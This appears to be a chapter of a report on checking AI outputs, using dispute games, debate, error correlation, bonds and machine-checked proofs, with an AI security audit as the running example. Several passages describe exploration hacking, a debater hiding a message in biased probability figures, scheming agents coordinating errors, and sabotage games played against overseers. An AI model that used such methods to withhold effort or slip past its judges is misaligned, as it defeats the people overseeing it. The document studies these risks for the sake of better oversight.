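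Giving a model different instructions is more promising. Naik and colleagues used an AI agent to search for prompts that would make a small model find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. One prompt told the model to repair the proof and reject it if the repair was substantial. With 12 such prompts, at least one reading found the right error in at least 135 proofs, while the strictest prompt alone found it in 108. These numbers are somewhat inflated because the agent had tuned the prompts on the same proofs. Individual prompts also rejected up to 37% of correct proofs.

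To reduce false alarms, Naik and colleagues used a second set of 12 readings and accepted a proof only if at least eight approved it. On one set of proofs, this raised the average of a small model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones from 75.5% to 85.2%. A company could require such agreement among its own critics, but in an open dispute game a single challenger can object without consulting the others.

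Using a different model may help too. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model. The evidence is also weak because Song could not verify some of the review records.

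### When models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

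A challenger that would have made the same mistake as the proposer has no reason to object to it. Even if a company uses a critic from a rival developer, that critic might repeat the proposer's mistake.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, after adjusting for their accuracy, and that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. For example, one Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

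In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. A dispute game could do better than the vote if a lone correct model could prove its answer. Models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer, so without proof the referee would see one dissenter against many models that agree.

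Models also share mistakes when they predict events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different developers. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. A human specialist might therefore add more to a panel of AI critics than another model would, even if the specialist is less accurate.

AI critics sometimes endorse a false claim even when told to disagree. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a security flaw, though some had been explicitly told to attack that claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

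### Critics weaker than the proposer

A challenger may have to check a model more capable than itself. This can still work, because checking is often easier than solving. In Pandit and colleagues' study, models were usually more accurate at judging their own proof steps than at writing them. Naik and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy on correct proofs with its accuracy on flawed ones, and found that small open models scored within about 10 percentage points of the leading models.

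But stronger models also make mistakes that are harder to catch. Pandit and colleagues found that every critic they compared caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three proof writers, more easily than errors by the other two. Claude Sonnet 4 was also a poor critic of the stronger models' proofs. The small models in Naik and colleagues' study did worse mainly because they accepted flawed proofs, which is the worse mistake for a company deciding whether to release a program.

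Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with the capability gap between an overseer and its opponent in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had models of different strengths play games in which the overseer tries to catch or resist the opponent. They rated the models using Elo, a system from chess that predicts how often one player beats another. A player rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of games.

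In one debate game, two models defend opposite answers for three rounds and the overseer judges. Stronger judges were right more often on most of the question sets tested. Stronger debaters had no overall effect on the judge's success, as one would expect when one debater argues for the truth and the other against it.

Engels and colleagues then estimated how well a trusted model could oversee one rated 400 points higher, either directly or through a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Debate had the highest estimated chance of success of their four games, at 51.7%. A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time, so debate adds almost nothing at this gap.

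That gap is between the judge and the debaters, so the game does not test what happens when a weak challenger faces a strong proposer. A weak challenger would presumably make things worse for the judge.

Another of their games is closer to the security audit. One model hides a fault in a program that still passes its tests, and the overseer reads the code to decide whether it is suspicious. Engels and colleagues estimated that the overseer would have a 10.0% chance of success at a 400-point gap, assuming the trends continue without levelling off. This seems too pessimistic, because even the strongest models in the actual games beat the weakest overseers only about half the time. Stronger models produced more faults that worked, but those faults were no harder to spot.

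However, many of the hidden faults would have been obvious to a person, and the overseer knew to look for deliberate sabotage. The bug at line 1,204, by contrast, is an unintentional mistake in code that somebody wrote to look right.

### SWE-bench Verified: flaws that experts missed

Experts can also miss flaws they are looking for. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems that AI developers used for years to compare coding models. A model passes a problem if its solution passes hidden tests. Before releasing the set in August 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 candidate problems and remove those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests. Three engineers reviewed each problem independently.

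In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many unfair tests remained in the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It picked the 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

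They found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 problems. The most common flaw, in 35.5%, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify.

OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole set. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. The true number could be higher, because the audit probably passed over tests that accept wrong solutions. Those tests make a problem look easy, whereas tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so their problems were more likely to be chosen. A security report that misses a bug is like a test that accepts wrong solutions, because in both cases everything appears to be fine.

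OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro. According to Neuronfeed, OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that set's 731 public problems too.

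## When no challenger can recognise a bad output

A report that misses the bug at line 1,204 becomes final if nobody disputes it before the challenge window closes. The company's options then depend on why nobody did. Looking for the bug may have cost too much, or people may have suspected a bug but been unable to locate it. Someone may have found it and said nothing, or it may have been discovered only after the window closed. Possibly nobody available could have recognised it.

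### Bugs that someone could have found

Suppose a specialist would certainly find the bug in a full check, which takes 333 hours and costs about $50,000 at $150 an hour. Only about 7% of clean reports are wrong, so a volunteer would need a reward of more than $714,000 to break even. Finishing within a seven-day window would also take six people working eight hours a day. In a dispute game, a bug like this will usually go undetected. Debate does better because the developer pays for Bob to look, and an AI system can read 2,000 lines very quickly. The company could get the same benefit by hiring an opponent for this one report.

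A challenger may instead have good evidence of a bug but be unable to say where it is, as with an obfuscated argument. With no faulty step to show the referee, the challenger keeps quiet or loses its bond, and the report becomes final even if several people doubt it. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the protocol returns no answer if Alice's argument isn't stable enough, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. For a company deciding whether to trust a program with its customers' money, no answer is much better than an unfounded yes, but the company would also get no answer about many safe programs.

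### Bugs that surface late or stay secret

A thief might find the bug a year after the company releases the program. By then the operator has its bond back, and the dispute game provides no remedy. Debate would also have failed to prevent the theft if neither debater noticed the bug, although the developer could use the case to train later models.

Some challengers gain more by keeping quiet about a bug than by reporting it. One who finds the double-withdrawal bug can claim a $1,000 reward or wait until the program holds customers' money. If it will hold $5 million and the challenger estimates a 1% chance of stealing it all and escaping, waiting is worth $50,000 on average. An open challenge window lets thieves study the program too, a risk that a private audit mostly avoids.

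Bob can't spend stolen money, but he too might keep quiet about the bug. The safety case sketch warns of exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies during training so that training won't reinforce them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. If both debaters do this, the judge never hears about the bug.

### Bugs that nobody can see

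If every available challenger would miss the bug, checking more often doesn't help. Refereed delegation has a similar limit even for execution claims, where errors are easy to find. If all the providers in Verde return the same wrong output, there is no dispute and the client accepts it. Arun and colleagues explain that if the providers return different wrong outputs, the referee exposes all but one of them and accepts the remaining provider's output.

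Suppose provider A makes a mistake at step 700 and provider B makes one at step 500. The referee finds the first step where they differ, step 500, and rules against B. Nobody is left to dispute step 700, so A's wrong answer stands.

The company is in the same position if its challengers are honest but share a blind spot. Ten AI critics might all accept the audit report. In a debate, Alice would then probably win with the wrong answer, and training would reward the kind of report that missed the bug. Bob might still win by raising another objection that the judge happens to believe, but that wouldn't teach either of them to find the bug.

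### How large a bond would have to be

When challengers recognise some bad reports, a larger bond can make up for the ones they miss. Suppose somebody checks every report and notices a bad one with probability r. An operator who knowingly posts a false report gains G if nobody notices, and forfeits a bond of S if somebody does. Its average gain is (1 − r)G − rS, so deterring it requires

S ≥ G(1 − r)/r.

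If challengers check only one report in ten, the chance of catching a bad report falls to r/10, and the bond has to be larger still:

| Recognition rate | Bond needed if someone checks every report | Bond needed if someone checks one report in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 | 9G |
| 50% | G | 19G |
| 10% | 9G | 99G |
| 1% | 99G | 999G |
| 0% | No bond is enough | No bond is enough |

If challengers recognise only 1% of bad reports, an operator who stands to gain $100 from one has to post a bond of at least $9,900, even if someone checks every report. If a thief offers the operator $1 million for a clean report, the bond has to be at least $99 million. That is more than ten times the bond Arbitrum recommends for a system that holds billions of dollars.

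Rewards also have to rise. If a check costs $10 and the reward is $1,000, a challenger who recognises 1% of bad reports earns an average of $10 from checking a report that is certain to be bad, which only covers the cost. If one report in 100 is bad, the reward has to be at least $100,000 to cover the cost of checking.

These calculations assume that the operator knows its report is false. No penalty can deter a mistake that the operator doesn't know about. In February 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's attempts at ten research-level maths problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI thought at least five of the attempts were likely to be correct, but one that it had been confident about turned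 out to be wrong. A bond would have punished OpenAI for that mistake without preventing it.

A penalty can still influence which model an operator chooses. With a $9,900 bond and a 1% recognition rate, an honest operator loses about $7 per clean report on average, because 7% of those reports are wrong. Switching to a model that misses half as many bugs would save about $3 a report. If the better model costs $5 more to run, the operator will keep the worse one and add $7 to its price.

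### What silence shows

A company might advertise that challengers successfully disputed only two of its last 1,000 reports. That would mean two bad reports if challengers notice every bad one, but about 200 if they notice only 1%. The rate of successful disputes depends on how many reports are bad and on how often somebody checks a bad one, notices the problem and proves it. A low dispute rate is therefore no evidence of a low error rate unless the company knows how often challengers successfully dispute bad reports.

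The same reasoning applies to a single report. Before the challenge window opens, a clean report from the promised model has about a 7% chance of being wrong. The table shows the chance that remains if nobody objects, assuming that challengers never object to a good report:

| Chance that a bad report draws an objection | Chance that an undisputed report is wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.7% |
| 30% | 5.0% |
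| 3% | 6.8% |
| 0% | 7.0% |

The 3% row applies if challengers examine one report in ten and notice 30% of the bad ones they examine. In that case, the company learns almost nothing when the challenge window closes without a challenge.

The company could estimate the recognition rate by planting errors, but only for the kinds of errors that people know how to plant. Software engineers sometimes use a method from wildlife counts instead. Two reviewers work separately, and the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors they both missed.

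Suppose a set of programs contains 100 bugs. Half are invisible to every reviewer, and each of two reviewers independently finds 40% of the rest. Each finds 20 bugs, and about 8 appear on both lists, so the method estimates a total of 20 × 20/8 = 50. This is the correct number of visible bugs, but nothing in the calculation reveals the other 50.

### Whether an equally capable opponent helps

Debate handles the problem of weak challengers well because Bob is often a copy of Alice, so he can know what she knows. If Alice noticed the bug and left it out of her report, Bob can probably notice it too and win the debate by pointing it out. Debate should therefore be much better than an open dispute game at exposing bugs that Alice is hiding.

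Equal ability doesn't help when Alice and Bob both miss a bug. Training might help. Bob earns a reward when he finds a bug that Alice missed, so both models may get better at finding them.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes what else would have to be true. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular way. The system here is an AI company's research agent, which works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre.

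The sketch compares debate with an imaginary process that produces every possible argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges assess every line of argument. Debate is meant to give nearly the same answers with a tiny fraction of the computation, so it can't be relied on to find a bug that the exhaustive process would miss.

The sketch gives two reasons why that process might fail. First, some knowledge comes from experience with many examples and is hard to turn into a step-by-step argument. An experienced reviewer may distrust the payment code without being able to say why. Second, a false argument can use one word in different senses. Alice might take "exploitable" to mean exploitable by customers in one part of her argument and by employees in another, and a judge who sees only one part won't notice the change in meaning. Cross-examination prevents this, but prover-estimator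 debate doesn't.

#### Trying hard enough in training

The safety case also requires evidence that the debaters have not been avoiding strategies that would earn them much more reward. One suggested test is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that she wasn't holding back. But her reward would also hold steady if Bob were holding back, and extra training may not stop him. The sketch describes the lack of reliable guarantees as a major gap.

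#### Keeping the stakes low

The argument works only if a few bad decisions can do little damage. During use, debaters examine every answer or action, and the developer retrains the agent after every k decisions. If each decision can add at most ρ to the loss and the training objective is perfect, the total loss over T decisions is at most about ρ × k × √T, ignoring a constant factor.

With ρ = $10 and k = 10, this comes to $10,000 over 10,000 decisions, or $1 per decision. Over a million decisions, it comes to $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. The average falls because retraining corrects the agent's mistakes along the way.

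In practice, debate would leave the agent wrong in some fraction ε of cases, which adds ρ × ε × T to the bound. When each decision involves $10, an error rate of 1% adds a tolerable 10 cents per decision, however long the retraining continues. But the company is making a single decision that could lose $5 million, so a 1% chance of error means an expected loss of $50,000, and retraining the agent afterwards won't recover any money lost.

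The sketch applies similar reasoning to sabotage, on the expectation that sabotage takes several bad actions. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. The chance of ten or more bad actions is less than one in ten million, but the chance of at least one is 63%. In the company's case, one missed bug is enough. A scheming agent might also coordinate its errors, which is one reason to reset the data centre between runs.

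#### Random and systematic mistakes

A judge's random mistakes do little harm in training because honest answers still win most debates, but systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If judges always believe that a check before a payment makes the payment safe, Alice will learn to use that argument more often. A shared blind spot could do more harm through debate than through a dispute game, because training would spread it to every later report.

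The sketch recommends a stricter test for the agent's final paper, in which the developer holds several debates about the paper and uses it only if it passes all of them. The extra debates add little if they all fail to expose a false paper for the same reason.

The sketch, from May 2025, describes its own argument as "not strong with current techniques". It is useful as a list of what debate needs. One of those requirements is that the stakes are low, and the company's decision clearly fails it.

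### Winning honestly with a hidden aim

A debate can also mislead a judge who reaches the right verdict. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a debater who wins honestly while pursuing a second aim. In their example, Alice is debating whether a bridge is unsafe. She can show that it is, but she also wants to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage, so she chooses evidence that supports both claims. An opponent who looks only for false statements would find nothing to object to in her evidence.

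An audit report could be slanted in the same way. If the program has four bugs, Alice needs only one to show that it isn't safe. She could pick the one in a supplier's code and leave the company thinking that the supplier is the main problem.

Holland and colleagues analyse a mathematical version of this in doubly-efficient debate, where Alice states the probability of each uncertain step. Both debaters estimate these probabilities from samples, so Bob has to tolerate small differences. Alice can therefore send a message by shifting all her figures slightly up, or the opposite message by shifting them slightly down. In the least sensitive case they analyse, where K = 1, she can shift each figure by almost 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points. Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the underlying computation implies.

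The effect is almost undetectable in a single figure, but it builds up over many. Suppose the debate has 5.76 million independent steps, each with an even chance of a yes. A bias of 1/2,400 per step produces about 2,400 extra yeses, while chance typically shifts the total by about 1,200 either way. A reader who knew what to look for could correctly identify Alice's message about 98% of the time.

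As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let Bob object if Alice's figures lean in one direction over the last W steps, even when no single figure is far enough off to challenge. By their formula, 256 steps are enough to catch a bias of 1/2,400, but catching a bias one tenth as large takes 25,600, and the judge's work grows with the number of steps. Alice could probably also evade the check by alternating the direction of her bias in a prearranged pattern, because the check uses only the average.

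These results are purely theoretical, so they don't show how often real debaters would do this. But they show that an honest debate can still influence the judge in ways the rules don't control.

### Requiring a proof before acceptance

The company could avoid relying on challengers by accepting only claims that come with a machine-checkable proof. A large release of AI-written mathematics shows both the benefits and the limits of this approach.

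On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by a model it had not released. Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. The other results are much like outputs in an optimistic game because they are open to objections, but they have no bond behind them.

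#### What reviewers have found

One day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

Accounts differ on who found the problem. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. It is therefore unclear whether a challenger succeeded or the proposer corrected itself.

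Only three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) have been withdrawn, but this is little evidence of how many are wrong, because checking hundreds of them takes a long time. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 in his own field. He found seven that seemed relevant to him, and only one with a Lean proof, according to Infobae. The independent group that advised OpenAI on the release said its involvement did not validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

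Even experts find some manuscripts difficult to assess. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its reply described at least one high-profile result as "a serious hallucination". That reply alone can't establish whether the objection is correct or a false alarm.

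Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable. According to Infobae, he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

Those failures affect how far the successes can be trusted. Leech and colleagues report that the model attempted about 4,000 problems. If it wrongly claimed success on 1% of the problems it couldn't solve, nearly 40 of the 372 published results would be false.

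#### What a Lean proof leaves to check

A Lean proof greatly reduces what people have to check. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove a result about the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues report that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. A mathematician who trusts Lean can read those nine lines instead of the manuscript.

Someone still has to read the nine lines, because a correct proof can prove the wrong statement. When Leech and colleagues published their analysis on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release matched the original problems. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

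An error in a result that has no formal proof can spread to results that rely on it. One manuscript presents an argument that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The argument relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. If the new argument and those two results each had an independent 95% chance of being right, there would be only an 86% chance that the conclusion was soundly supported.

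Requiring a proof may be becoming practical in mathematics. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included Lean proofs of all ten results. According to Mint, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, and 17 hours to formalise and verify it. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* reports that OpenAI later used Lean to confirm three more results.

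Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company could handle its audit report similarly, relying on the proved claims immediately and treating the rest as unverified.

For example, the operator could try to prove that no sequence of requests lets a customer withdraw more than their balance. The bug at line 1,204 would make such a proof impossible, even if nobody had noticed the bug. The company would still have to decide whether the statement to be proved covers everything it means by "no exploitable bug". For instance, the statement doesn't cover a flaw that lets customers see each other's balances.

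### Limiting the damage and checking again later

If the operator can't prove a claim, the company can limit how much it would lose if the claim is wrong. It could let the program hold only $10,000 for the first three months and delay every withdrawal by two days. These limits would bring the decision closer to the low-stakes setting that the safety case requires. They would also make the problem easier to recognise, because staff can see that the accounts don't balance without knowing anything about line 1,204. A thief who has found the bug could wait until the company removes the limit, so a permanent delay on large withdrawals would probably be more useful than a trial period.

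A longer challenge window helps if people discover flaws gradually. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that somebody notices the bug. The chance that somebody notices it in time is 0.47% with a seven-day window and 21.5% with a one-year window. The bond needed to deter a deliberate cheat falls from about 212G to 3.6G.

The company can use the report and release the program immediately while keeping the operator's bond locked for a year, as long as it also limits its own losses. The operator will charge for this, since locking up $9,900 for a year costs about $495 if the money could earn 5% elsewhere. The extra time lets challengers use newer models, which may find bugs that today's models miss. If nobody ever finds the bug, the longer window only adds to the cost.

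A service can use later evidence to audit old reports, including those that nobody disputed. Once a year, it could choose 100 old clean reports at random, re-examine the same programs with the latest models and look for records of thefts. If seven of the reports are wrong, the service can estimate an error rate of about 7% without relying on anyone having objected at the time. It could then seize any bonds still locked behind the wrong reports, and developers could use the mistakes to train better models.

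OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified used a similar approach, although it didn't choose the problems at random. Even a later audit gives only a minimum for how many bad outputs were missed, because the new reviewers can miss some too. A program that has never lost money may still have a bug if no one has tried to attack it.
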